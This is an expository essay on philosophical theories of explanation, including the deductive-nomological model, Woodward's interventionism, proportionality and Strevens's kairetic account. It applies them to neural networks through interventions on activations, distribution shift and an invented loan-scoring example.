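# Abstraction and Causal Structure in Explanations of Learning Systems

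## What an explanation is and what a learning system is

To explain something is to say why it happened or why it is so. The police explain a crash by the driver's speed and the ice on the road, and palaeontologists explain the extinction of the dinosaurs by the impact of an asteroid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a field guide to birds, which can describe birds accurately without explaining anything about them. Philosophers disagree about what separates explanation from description, but most hold that an explanation cites what its subject causally depends on and leaves out detail that makes no difference.

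Both ideas now matter to people who build software, because many computer systems learn from data and nobody writes down the rules they end up following. Researchers who ask why such a system gave a certain answer, or whether it will keep giving good ones, first have to decide what counts as an explanation. Some of them have formulated the philosophers' two ideas mathematically.

An explanation has two parts. The explanandum is the thing to be explained, and the explanans is whatever explains it.

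### Explaining as deriving

Most of the modern debate about explanation descends from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), which opens with the example of a mercury thermometer. When someone plunges the thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the glass expands and leaves more room inside, and the column sinks. Then the mercury warms up too, expands much more than the glass did, and rises. This account contains particular facts (the tube is glass, it is partly full of mercury, it is now in hot water) and general laws (how much glass and mercury expand when heated, how poorly glass conducts heat). Together they logically imply that the mercury will fall and then rise.

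Hempel and Oppenheim generalised from such cases. On their account, an explanation is an argument with the explanans as its premises and the explanandum as its conclusion. It must meet four conditions. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises. At least one premise must be a general law, and the argument must fail without it. The premises must be testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation. They must also be true. If strong evidence were enough, an explanation would be correct while the evidence favoured it and stop being correct when new findings came in. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological (DN) model; "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law.

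The DN model ties explanation closely to prediction. Anyone who had known the facts and laws about the thermometer beforehand could have used the same argument to predict the dip, and Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation that could not have been used this way is incomplete. The model also leaves out the word "cause", because Hempel thought causation was too obscure to build on. He hoped to analyse it through laws, which he took to be a special kind of regularity.

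It turned out to be hard to say what distinguishes a law from a generalisation that merely happens to be true. In *The First Decade (1948-57)*, a chapter of his history of the debate, Wesley Salmon compares two generalisations and supposes both to be true: no sphere of gold weighs more than 100,000 kilograms, and no sphere of enriched uranium does. The uranium generalisation is a law, because a lump that size would explode long before it could be assembled, while the gold one merely happens to be true. Only the law supports answers to what-if questions, which ask how things would have gone had something been different. Salmon found no way to identify laws without already knowing which what-if claims are true or relying on an equally disputed notion of physical possibility.

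Another early objection was that people give good explanations without citing laws. Michael Scriven gave the example of a man who says that he caused an inkwell to spill by knocking the desk with his knee. Hempel replied that by saying "caused", the man tacitly asserts a law connecting knocks with spills. This reply saves the DN model only if laws can replace causes in explanations, and two examples suggest that they cannot.

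### A flagpole and a packet of pills

Explanation has a direction, which logical derivation alone does not supply. A flagpole of height *h* stands on level ground, with the sun at angle *a* above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the pole's shadow has length *s* = *h* / tan *a*. A ten-metre pole with the sun at 45 degrees casts a ten-metre shadow, and this derivation seems to explain the shadow's length well. The height of the pole can also be derived from the shadow and the angle, *h* = *s* × tan *a*, using the same law and equally true premises. This second derivation meets all four conditions, yet nobody thinks that the pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow.

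The other case concerns John Jones, a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and Jones takes them, so he does not become pregnant. The argument is valid, its premises are true, and the generalisation has as good a claim to be a law as many others. It fails as an explanation because the pills are irrelevant. Jones would not have become pregnant without them either. Salmon, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sums up the problem by saying that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

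Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, concedes that several technical devices can keep examples like the pills out of the DN model, although he thinks the problem is worse for explanations that rest on probabilities. The flagpole example is harder to dismiss, and so is a related one about a barometer. A sailor can predict a storm from a sharp fall in the barometer's reading, but the fall does not explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. If the link between readings and storms is a law, the sailor's forecast satisfies the DN model without explaining the storm. It is therefore possible to predict an event without explaining it, which will matter a good deal for machines that people build to predict.

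Some philosophers kept the derivations and added the demand that a good explanation unify many phenomena. Salmon concluded more directly that an explanation must cite causes. The pole clearly causes the shadow and not the reverse, but this leaves open what a cause is, and Salmon first tried to answer in terms of probability. A factor *C* is statistically relevant to an outcome *B* within a group *A* when P(*B* | *A* and *C*) differs from P(*B* | *A*), that is, when learning about *C* changes the probability of *B*. The test handles the Jones example, because the probability of pregnancy among men is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are statistically irrelevant.

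Probabilities alone do not generally reveal the direction of causation. If atmospheric pressure drives both the barometer and the storm, readings and storms will be correlated, but not among days with the same pressure. The same pattern follows if the barometer's needle controls the pressure and the pressure brings the storm. The two hypotheses differ on whether forcing the needle down with a finger would bring on bad weather, which anybody can check. Representing that difference requires a description of what would happen if somebody intervened.

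### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is such a description. It consists of a set of variables and a rule for each that determines its value from the values of other variables. Variables whose values come from outside the model are assigned values instead of being computed by a rule.

A circuit with a switch, a current and a lamp can be modeled with three variables, each 1 for on and 0 for off. The rules are Current = Switch and Lamp = Current. Closing the switch sets Switch = 1, so Current = 1 and Lamp = 1. The rules leave many conditions unstated, such as that the battery has charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) makes the same point about a gas grill, where the equations for the flame hold only if there is enough oxygen, a condition the model leaves implicit.

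So far the rules are ordinary equations, so Current = Switch could also be written Switch = Current. Interventions give them a direction. An intervention sets a variable directly and affects other things only through that variable. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces the variable's rule with a constant and leaves every other rule alone. Cutting the wire replaces Current = Switch with Current = 0. The switch stays closed because cutting the wire doesn't change its setting, but the lamp goes out because its rule still sets it equal to the current.

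If we open the switch and light the bulb from a separate battery, we replace Lamp = Current with Lamp = 1, while the switch stays open and no current flows in its wire. We could infer that the switch was closed from seeing the lamp lit in the undisturbed circuit, but not from lighting it ourselves. Not every way of changing the lamp counts as an intervention on it. Unscrewing the bulb would darken it but would also break the circuit, stopping the current by a route that doesn't pass through the lamp's state.

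This apparatus gives the right answer in both troublesome examples. James Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, works through the flagpole. Shortening the pole changes the shadow, and so does replacing the sun with a lamp at a different angle. Changing the shadow, perhaps by putting up a barrier that keeps sunlight off the pole, changes neither the pole's height nor the angle of the light. The arrows therefore run from height and angle to shadow. In the Jones example, an intervention that takes away his pills doesn't change the outcome. The convention for writing causal models reflects the same point, since a variable's rule omits any other variable that never makes a difference to it. Woodward has made interventions the basis of a full account of explanation.

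Real changes are often less drastic than cutting a wire. A soft intervention alters a variable's rule, or adds a new influence to it, without disconnecting the variable from its usual causes. Fitting a dimmer to a circuit is an example. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) criticizes earlier formal work on simplifying causal models for covering only hard interventions, which do disconnect the variable. Hard interventions are still easier to define and carry out, especially inside a computer.

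### Networks, training and new cases

The learning systems in this report are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small, similar steps. The input numbers might encode a photograph, a sentence or a day's weather measurements. A unit carries out each step by multiplying every number it receives by a weight, adding up the results and applying a simple function to the total. Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights 2 and −1, and its function replaces any negative total with zero. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the unit outputs 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so it outputs 0.

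A unit's activation is the number it passes on. Units come in layers, and in the simplest design each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs, until the last layer produces the output. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights. In ordinary use, the activations change with each input while the weights stay the same.

Training sets the values of the weights, which usually start out random. Engineers supply examples, often paired with the right answers, and a training program measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The program then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, adjusts the weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process many times. The engineers choose the design, the examples and the measure of error, but not the individual weights, and they may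 not know what procedure the trained network carries out.

A network fits the definition of a causal model exactly. Its activations are variables, and each has a rule, a weighted sum followed by a simple function, that fixes its value from earlier ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network as a low-level causal model and contrasts it with the simpler high-level models that researchers propose as accounts of what the network computes. Hard interventions work the same way in a network as in any other causal model. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) represents them as replacing the mechanisms of the chosen variables with constant functions. In practice, a researcher overwrites an activation with another number and lets the later layers run. Economists and doctors can rarely change one variable so cleanly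 or rerun the same case with everything else unchanged.

Knowing this low-level model completely does not settle what the explanation is. Anyone who has the weights and the input can derive the output line by line, from true premises to a conclusion that follows from them, much as the DN model requires. But the derivation may run to billions of multiplications, most of which might have come out slightly differently without affecting the answer, and it would satisfy few people who ask why the network answered as it did.

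A large enough network can reproduce the right answer for every training example and still fail on other cases. Generalisation is success on cases outside the training data. Engineers usually measure it by setting some examples aside before training and testing the network on them afterwards. These examples come from the same source as the training data, so the test may not show how well the network will do on later data in which different inputs are common, or in which inputs and right answers are related differently. Such a difference between the training data and later data is called a distribution shift.

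### Three different questions

Suppose a weather service trains a network to forecast storms from a coastal station's records, and the barometer reading affects its forecasts more than any other input. The network does well on days the engineers held out of training. Someone who asks for an explanation might want any of three things.

They might want to know why the world behaves as the data show, for example why storms follow falling readings. Changes in pressure and the weather systems behind them move the needle and bring the storm, so the answer describes the atmosphere and not the network.

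Someone might instead want to know why the trained system gave a particular output, such as a storm warning on Tuesday. The barometer reading is part of this answer, because the network would not have given the warning if the reading had been higher and the other inputs the same. The reading helps explain the warning, although it does not explain the storm. Treating the inputs that drive a network's forecasts as causes of the events it forecasts confuses these two kinds of explanation. The output can be explained even when the forecast is wrong.

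Or they might want to know why the network succeeds on days that were not in its training data. The explanation has to cover what the network computes, how training produced that computation rather than a list of past days, and what the new days have in common with the old ones. In this example, part of the answer is that the instrument still works and is still at the coast.

Suppose the service moves the station up a mountain, where air pressure is lower in all weather, without retraining the network. The network now issues warnings on calm days. The move hasn't changed what causes storms or how the network turns a low reading into a warning, so the earlier answers about the world and the output still hold. But the warnings are no longer reliable, because their success depended on a link between readings and storms that the move altered. We can therefore explain correctly how a network produces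 its outputs without knowing whether those outputs will be right elsewhere.

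## Explaining by interventions and what-if questions

A sailor can use a barometer to predict a storm but not to prevent one. James Woodward built his theory of explanation on this difference between prediction and control. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), he holds that explanatory relationships are those that could in principle be used "for manipulation and control". The theory needs an exact definition of manipulation and an account of what an explanation requires besides a cause.

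### When one variable causes another

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* defines "*C* causes *E*" as true if and only if some possible intervention that changes *C* would also change *E* or the probabilities of its different values. *C* and *E* are variables, so each must have at least two possible values. On this reading, "smoking causes lung cancer" means that changing whether people smoke, in the right way, would change how likely they are to get lung cancer. Ordinary records can support this claim without an experiment, but it is still a claim about what an intervention would do.

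The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions for intervening on *C* "in the right way". The intervention alone must fix the value of *C*, overriding its usual causes. It must not affect *E* by a route that bypasses *C*. Nothing that causes the intervention may affect *E* by such a route. And the intervention must not change *E*'s other causes, except those on the path through *C*. A badly run drug trial can violate several of these conditions. If patients know they are getting the drug, hope may help them recover regardless of the drug's own effect, so the intervention affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug. If doctors choose the healthier patients for treatment, the patients' health influences both who gets the drug and who recovers.

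Woodward describes a clean intervention on a barometer. An experimenter uses a random number generator to choose a high or low reading, moves the dial there and nails it in place. Over many repetitions, the readings are no longer correlated with storms. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | reading = low) differs from P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm), where "do" marks a value that somebody has set rather than merely observed. (Observing and setting are the lower two rungs of what Pearl calls the ladder of causation, with counterfactuals at the top.) Choosing the reading at random matters because an experimenter who watched the weather and moved the dial to match would still see readings and storms go together, even though the dial has no effect on storms.

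These conditions use the word "cause", so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this but denies that the circularity is vicious. To judge whether a drug trial was free of confounding, we need to know how the patients were assigned and what else affects recovery, but not whether the drug works.

### From a cause to an explanation

An explanation of why *E* has the value *e* needs a true causal generalisation, *E* = *f*(*C*), and initial conditions, *C* = *c*, which together imply *E* = *e*. This resembles the DN model, with a causal generalisation in place of a law. Woodward adds that the generalisation must let us answer what-if questions about the explanandum, that is, how *E* would have changed if the initial conditions had been different.

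Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, illustrates this with the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Physicists use Coulomb's law to add up the contributions of small pieces of the wire and get a field strength of λ/(2πε₀*r*), where λ is the charge per unit of length, *r* is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The derivation shows that the field was to be expected. It also shows that doubling the charge would double the field and doubling the distance would halve it, and the same method gives the field of a wire bent into a circle or wound into a coil. Replacing copper with iron would not change the field, so the type of metal is irrelevant to the explanation.

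John Jones's birth control pills fail this added requirement because stopping them would change nothing. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, therefore count the pills as no explanation at all, rather than a poor one. The flagpole's shadow also fails the requirement as an explanation of the pole's height, because intervening on the shadow does not change the height.

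Naming a cause answers only one what-if question, namely what would have happened without it. A generalisation can answer many, and it doesn't have to be a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward's example is a formula for the height of a plant:

*Y* = *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + *U*

Here *X*₁ is the amount of water, *X*₂ is the amount of fertiliser, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the height added per unit of each, and *U* represents everything else that affects the height. The equation explains the plant's height if moderate changes in water and fertiliser would change the height by roughly the amounts it predicts, even though botanists would not call it a law.

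### Invariance

The plant formula fails if somebody drowns the plant or heats it to 1,000 °C, but a generalisation used in an explanation only has to be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some changes. Those changes must include interventions on the variables it relates, because almost any true statement holds under changes of some kind. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true when the weather changes, but it can't explain why a particular coin is a dime, because putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime.

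Invariance comes in degrees. Hooke's law, *F* = −*kX*, relates the force of a spring to how far someone stretches it. Doubling the stretch doubles the force, until the spring deforms or breaks. Newton's inverse-square law of gravitation, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², holds for a far wider range of masses and distances, but it too breaks down where the effects of general relativity become important. Both laws can provide explanations. On Woodward's account, what we call laws of nature are generalisations with very wide invariance and a precise mathematical form, so no sharp line separates them from the gardener's formula.

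Hitchcock and Woodward require a generalisation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, not just at scattered points across a wide range. This rules out a version of Galileo's law of fall that they construct to give the right answer at a few chosen heights and nonsense in between, which they compare to a stopped watch. How someone makes the change can also matter. Pouring a season's water on the plant on the last day will not make it grow, even if the total is the same. A formula with a separate variable for each week's water, instead of one for the total, would hold under more kinds of watering.

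### Why Newton's explanation is deeper than Galileo's

Ignoring air resistance, a stone dropped near the Earth's surface falls a distance *h* = 4.9*t*² metres in *t* seconds. This form of Galileo's law of fall explains why a stone dropped from 44.1 metres lands after three seconds. We can also use it to calculate how long the fall would have taken from half the height, but not how long the same fall would take on Mars.

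With Newton's laws we can replace the 4.9 by *GM*/(2*R*²), where *M* and *R* are the planet's mass and radius. This comes to 4.9 for the Earth and about 1.85 for Mars, where the same fall takes roughly 4.9 seconds. The planet is a background condition in Galileo's law, but its mass and radius are variables in Newton's explanation, which therefore answers what-if questions that Galileo's does not. Hitchcock and Woodward consider Newton's explanation deeper for this reason, because they hold that depth depends on the range of what-if questions an explanation answers about its own explanandum.

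A deeper explanation in this sense is not always more accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward concede that a biological theory of plant growth could be deeper than the gardener's formula and still predict heights less well. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, and Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, object that this measure of depth always favours the most detailed description available.

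An explanation can also gain scope, the range of systems to which it applies, without gaining depth. Under Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. Joining this law to Galileo's law with an "and" gives a statement that applies to both gases and falling stones, so it has wider scope than either law alone. Suppose we want to know why the pressure in a cylinder doubled. Using Boyle's law, we can explain that it doubled because someone halved the volume, and we can work out what the pressure would have been at other volumes. Adding Galileo's law doesn't help us answer any further questions about the pressure.

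This solves a problem that Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a footnote in 1948. Galileo's law follows approximately from Newton's laws, but it also follows from the conjunction of Galileo's law and Boyle's law. Both derivations are valid, but only the one from Newton's laws explains anything, and the DN model provided no good way to distinguish them. Hitchcock and Woodward answer that changing the Earth's mass or radius would change the law of fall, whereas changing the pressure or volume of a gas would not.

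Suppose that one kind of neural circuit occurs in animals from snails to humans and another in a single species of snail, and that the generalisations about each hold under the same interventions. By the same reasoning, Hitchcock and Woodward hold that the two sets of generalisations explain equally deeply. We would learn nothing new about what the first circuit's behaviour depends on by finding it in another animal.

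### A loan model and its borrowers

The following example is constructed, and all its numbers are invented. A lender uses a model with two inputs. *I* is the applicant's yearly income in thousands of dollars, and *P* is the postcode, 1 for a district called Hillside and 0 for one called Lowtown. The output is a score *S*, meant to be the percentage chance that the applicant will repay:

*S* = 56 + 0.5*I* + 10*P*

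The lender approves anyone who scores at least 80. Ana earns $40,000 and lives in Lowtown. She scores 56 + 20 + 0 = 76, so the lender turns her down.

To explain her score of 76, we use the formula as the generalisation and her income and postcode as the initial conditions. If we change her postcode from Lowtown to Hillside and leave her income at 40, her score rises to 86. If we instead keep her postcode in Lowtown and raise her income to 50, her score rises to 81. She would need an income of 48 to be approved in Lowtown. Her name is irrelevant because it isn't in the formula.

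We have to hold one input fixed while changing the other. If Ana really moved to Hillside and found a better-paid job there, her score would rise partly through her income, so the move would not be an intervention on her postcode alone. Anyone with access to the model can instead type in a different postcode and leave her income unchanged. A neural network would have no such readable formula, but we could still change one input and run it again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interventionists count a computational explanation as causal if it correctly describes how outputs vary under interventions on inputs. Some philosophers who think explanations must describe mechanisms regard such an account as at best a sketch, because it leaves out the parts that produce the outputs.

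Whether Ana would repay is a different question. Suppose that the actual chance of repayment, in per cent, is

*T* = 50 + 0.5*I* + 20*V*

where *V* is 1 for borrowers with savings and 0 for those without. Postcode makes no difference to it. But at every level of income, 80% of Hillside borrowers have savings and only 30% of Lowtown borrowers do. Savings therefore add an average of 16 points in Hillside and 6 in Lowtown. The lender has no data on savings, so its records show only that people in Hillside repay more often, by 10 points, than people in Lowtown with the same income. The model has picked up exactly this difference, and its scores match the repayment rates in the records perfectly.

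Ana has no savings. Her score and her actual chance of repaying respond differently to the same interventions:

| Intervention | Score | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 70% |
| Set postcode to Hillside | 86 | 70% |
| Raise income to $50,000 | 81 | 75% |
| Give her savings | 76 | 90% |

Her postcode helps explain her score but not her chance of repaying, while her savings help explain her chance of repaying but not her score. Moving to Hillside would get her the loan without changing her chance of defaulting. If many people in Lowtown rented Hillside addresses to get loans, the model would overrate them by 10 points on average. Scores match repayment rates perfectly in the records, but this match is not invariant under interventions on postcode.

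The lender could not discover this from its records of income, postcode and repayment. Those records would look the same if living in Hillside itself made people 10 points more likely to repay, perhaps because jobs there are steadier. Woodward makes the general point that two systems of equations used in economics can imply the same statistics but different effects of an intervention. To find out which explanation is right, the lender could start recording savings, or look for borrowers who changed district for reasons unrelated to their finances.

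### What makes a what-if claim true

Ana would have scored 86 with a Hillside postcode, and anyone can see what makes this true by inspecting the formula. Most what-if claims, such as "If I let go of this bottle, it will fall", have no written formula behind them. Many philosophers think such a claim needs something to ground it, like a power in the bottle or the laws of nature. They complain that Woodward bases explanation on what-if claims and never says what grounds them.

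Woodward replies that science already supplies the only ground we need. Newton's theory of gravitation explains why the bottle would fall. If a drug would help patients recover, there is presumably some biochemical explanation, whether or not anyone has found it. Critics want a ground that can be described without mentioning what would or must happen. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward calls this demand a metaphysical doctrine that needs its own argument. Woodward (2014) answers the critics at length in *Interventionism and the Missing Metaphysics*, written as a dialogue.

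The reply does not refute them. Newton's theory also supports what-if claims, so someone who finds all such claims mysterious will find the theory mysterious too, and philosophers have not settled whether laws can be described without them. Woodward (2023), in *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, leaves open whether an account based on underlying laws and mechanisms might better capture the content of causal claims. But a researcher can find out whether a drug works without resolving any of these questions.

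In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2023) instead ask what the world must be like for causal reasoning to succeed as often as it does. They point out that many variables are statistically independent of one another, that clean interventions are often possible, and that the large-scale behaviour of many systems hardly depends on their microscopic details. If everything were correlated with everything else, nobody could run a randomised trial, because there would be no independent way to assign patients. These ordinary facts help explain why thinking in terms of interventions works, but they do not provide the kind of ground that the critics asked for.

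### Interventions that nobody could carry out

The moon's gravity causes the tides, but nobody can move the moon. It may even be physically impossible to move it without affecting the tides in some other way. If we dragged it out of place with another massive body, that body would pull on the oceans too. A strict reading of the interventionist definition of causation might then seem to imply that the moon does not cause the tides.

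Woodward answers that an intervention can count as possible without being physically possible, as long as we can describe the change coherently and have a well-supported theory for working out what would follow. For example, Newton's theory lets us calculate the tides for a moon at twice the distance, whether or not anything could move it there. Marcellesi, in *Interventionism*, argues that the status of interventions as possible or impossible is a problem with no easy fix. Woodward's answer does make some causal claims depend on a fairly loose notion of coherence. It works well for the moon because Newton's theory is so good, but less well where no comparable theory exists.

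In other cases the problem is how the cause is described. We have no clear idea what changing a raven into a kitten would involve, so it is unclear what it means to say that being a raven causes blackness. Some philosophers are content to write an equation with a variable for the kind of animal and set it to any value. Woodward's stricter version calls for replacing the claim with one about something we know how to change, such as the genes and biochemical pathways that produce the pigment.

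Several statisticians have raised the same worry about treating race as a cause, since it is unclear what it would mean to change an applicant's race while leaving the rest of their life as it was. If the lender's model had an input for race, changing that entry would be a clear intervention and would show whether the score depends on it. But someone who claims that race affects repayment has to specify what they would change, for example how employers treat applicants based on their perceived race.

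## How much detail an explanation should keep

A pigeon named Sophie pecks at anything that is a shade of red and at nothing else. If she pecks at a scarlet chip, we could say she did so because it was red or because it was scarlet. Both descriptions are true, and she would not have pecked if the chip had been blue, so both count as causes under the interventionist definition. Most people prefer "red". The philosopher Stephen Yablo, who introduced the example in 1992, took it to show that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to bring the effect about and no more. By this standard, "scarlet" is too specific, because any red would have done, and "coloured" is too general, because Sophie would have ignored a green chip.

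### Red or scarlet

In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo makes the idea exact with a relation he calls screening off. A candidate cause *x* screens off another, *y*, from an effect *e* if *e* would still have occurred had *x* occurred without *y*. Sophie would have pecked at a crimson chip, which is red without being scarlet, so redness screens off scarletness. She would not have pecked at a chip that was coloured without being red, so being coloured does not screen off redness. Yablo counts being red as a part of being scarlet, much as "it is raining" is part of "it is raining and cold". He requires that no part of a cause screens it off, and that the cause screens off everything it is part of. Redness meets both conditions and scarletness fails the first. He mainly wants to apply this to the mind, where if a man with a headache would have winced even if his pain had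 had a different basis in the brain, the pain is better proportioned to the wince than the brain state is.

Requiring a cause to be no more specific than its effect needs is too strict as a test of whether a causal claim is true. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagine two quantities, *X* and *Y*, related so that *Y* is 6 both when *X* is 3 and when *X* is 22. If *X* is 3, that value is more specific than the effect needs, but it would be absurd to deny that *X*'s being 3 caused *Y* to be 6.

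Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, agrees and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. A causal claim can imply a dependence that does not exist, such as that Sophie pecks at any coloured chip. It can also omit one that does, as when someone says only that she pecks at scarlet and leaves out crimson and maroon. Other things being equal, Woodward prefers the claim that represents more of what the explanandum depends on. On this view "red" is better than "scarlet" because it covers more of the colours that make Sophie peck, though it describes the chip less precisely.

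Ordinary people may reason this way too. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Lien and Cheng's experiments in 2000 found that similar considerations strongly influence causal judgements, but no one seems to have studied how people judge cases like Sophie's.

The preference is hard to turn into a rule. An earlier version by Woodward required, roughly, that each change in the cause go with a change in the effect. Franklin-Hall pointed out that a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, meets this requirement perfectly, because Sophie pecks at scarlet but not at cyan. If the variable must also cover every way of getting a peck, the best explanation becomes that Sophie saw red or was fed or had her chin tickled or had her cerebellum electrically stimulated, since any of these might make her peck. Franklin-Hall says that explanations at such a high level of abstraction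 cause "explanatory hypoxia".

Woodward replies that colour and tickling are separate variables, because an experimenter can change either without the other, and a blindfold would block the effect of the colour but not of the tickling. Merging them into one variable hides these facts. He offers no general rule for when merging is allowed.

### Taking a broken window apart

In *Depth*, Michael Strevens (2011) starts instead with all the physical detail and removes whatever the explanation doesn't need. He calls this the kairetic account, from the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point. He holds that a good explanation gives the least detailed causal story that still makes the event certain or at least highly probable.

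Suppose a brick breaks a window. To explain this, we start with true statements about the brick, the glass and the laws of physics, from which it follows that the window breaks. The derivation has to follow the causal process, so deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow would not qualify. We then delete every statement the derivation does not need, such as the brick's colour, and weaken the others as far as we can while the conclusion still follows. For example, suppose a 2-kilogram brick moving at 5 metres per second has a momentum of 10 kilogram-metres per second, and anything above 6 would have broken this pane. We can then replace the exact mass and speed with "a momentum above 6". We can also drop most of the detail about the state of the glass, because it affects where the cracks run but not whether the window breaks. The factors that remain are the difference-makers. To explain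 why the glass broke into exactly these pieces, we would have to put much of the detail back.

We still need a rule for when to stop removing detail. "A brick or a sonic boom hit the window" is less specific than "a brick hit the window" and still implies that the window broke, but it is a worse explanation. Strevens therefore requires cohesion, which means that the different physical processes that would make the description true must be close to each other in the space of possible physical processes. Bricks thrown at slightly different speeds meet this requirement, but a brick and a sonic boom do not.

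Critics find this requirement vague. Strevens counts the lift on wings made of different materials as cohesive. But suppose Billy and Suzy throw rocks along almost the same path, and Billy's arrives just before Suzy's and breaks a bottle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens has to say that these two processes are not neighbours, or Suzy's throw would count as a cause of the breaking. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that the procedure has to balance generality, cohesion and accuracy, but that he gives no way to measure any of them. The procedure works well for the brick, but harder cases require judgements that it does not explain how to make.

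Strevens's account makes good sense of idealisation, a deliberate falsehood that scientists keep because it helps. The standard explanation of Boyle's law assumes that gas molecules are infinitely small and never collide. They do collide, but Strevens argues that the collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law, so the falsehood is harmless and can even be informative. If a textbook left collisions out, a student might wonder whether the author had forgotten them. By explicitly assuming that they don't happen, the author signals that they don't matter.

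Many good explanations also omit things that do matter. Bhogal's *Difference-making and Deterministic Chance* gives the example of peas that are smooth because both parent plants carried only the gene variant for smoothness. A mutation could still have made the peas wrinkled, so the absence of one made a difference, yet geneticists rarely mention it. Bhogal argues that Woodward's account faces much the same problem. He proposes grading difference-makers, using probabilities over the physically possible ways things could have gone, and citing only those that make enough of a difference.

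### Lions, spiders and the same equations

Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall together. With *x* prey and *y* predators, the equations are

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *bxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *cxy* − *dy*

*a* is the rate at which the prey multiply without predators, and *d* is the rate at which predators die off without food. The *xy* terms represent encounters, which remove prey at a rate set by *b* and add predators at a rate set by *c*. The equations can apply to lions and zebras or to spiders and house flies. A lion's charge and a spider's web have little in common physically, so an explanation that covers both fails the cohesion requirement.

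Strevens allows such explanations by using what he calls a framework, a set of facts that we take for granted in an explanation. If we ask why a man survived, given that he had swallowed poison, the answer may be that he took an antidote. The antidote explains his survival only if we take the poison as given, even though the poison did not help him survive. In the same way, an ecologist can take it as given that one species eats the other and treat the details of hunting as a black box. Strevens accepts this as an explanation but ranks it below one that also describes how the predation works.

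Potochnik (2011), in *Explanation and Understanding*, objects that scientists do not appear to share this ranking. Biologists explain things by fitness, heritability and camouflage, which take physically different forms in different species, and they seldom try to eliminate these terms. She also argues that ignoring how predation works can improve an explanation, because it reveals that very different communities follow the same pattern. A biologist who wants to know how the pattern arises in a particular lake can change the framework and investigate the details.

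Strevens had already given a partial answer in his book, which Potochnik quotes. He is drawn to explanations that ignore underlying mechanisms, but he cannot see how to write a cohesion rule that admits them and still excludes "a brick or a sonic boom". He therefore accepts that there is "no single explanation of stability across the ecosystems in question". Potochnik thinks frameworks alone can distinguish these cases, depending on which causes an explanation describes and which it takes for granted.

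Potochnik and Strevens are partly answering different questions. The equations can explain why the zebras declined after the lions multiplied, even if we leave out how lions hunt, but they don't explain why the same equations also apply to spiders. Potochnik's objection is convincing for the zebras, but Strevens is right that a pattern shared by such different systems needs its own explanation.

### The mechanists' demand for parts

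The new mechanists, a group of philosophers including Carl Craver, William Bechtel and Stuart Glennan, think that explaining a phenomenon usually means describing the mechanism that produces it, which consists of parts, their activities and the way these are organised. The standard example is the action potential, the brief electrical pulse by which a nerve cell sends a signal. A mechanistic explanation describes the cell's membrane, the channels through it, the charged atoms on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. A drug trial may prove that a drug cures patients, but it does not show how the drug works.

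Craver applied the standard to a widely admired model of the action potential, published by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley in 1952. Its equations are based on how easily sodium and potassium cross the membrane at different voltages. The model gave a role to channels opening and closing but did not specify the molecular machinery responsible. Craver concluded that it was only a "mechanism sketch", an outline with gaps still to fill.

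Robert Batterman, Mazviita Chirimuuta, Lauren Ross and others reject the assumption behind this charge. They hold that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least need not make it worse. The interventionist account supports them up to a point. We can use the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to work out how the pulse would change if the voltage or the sodium concentration were different, whatever the channels are made of, but not to work out what a mutation in a channel protein would do. The model is incomplete as an account of channels, but that doesn't make it a bad explanation of the pulse.

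Craver and David Kaplan replied in 2020 with an account of what makes a mechanistic explanation complete. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if a complete explanation had to include everything that makes any difference to the phenomenon, every molecular explanation would need the quantum mechanics of its atoms, which mechanists do not want. They usually prefer to explain a gas's behaviour in terms of molecules rather than pressure and temperature, but they do not ask for the exact forces between the molecules. Craver and Kaplan look for a point at which an explanation is complete despite omitting some detail. This brings them closer to their critics, since both sides now accept omissions and disagree only about which ones are legitimate.

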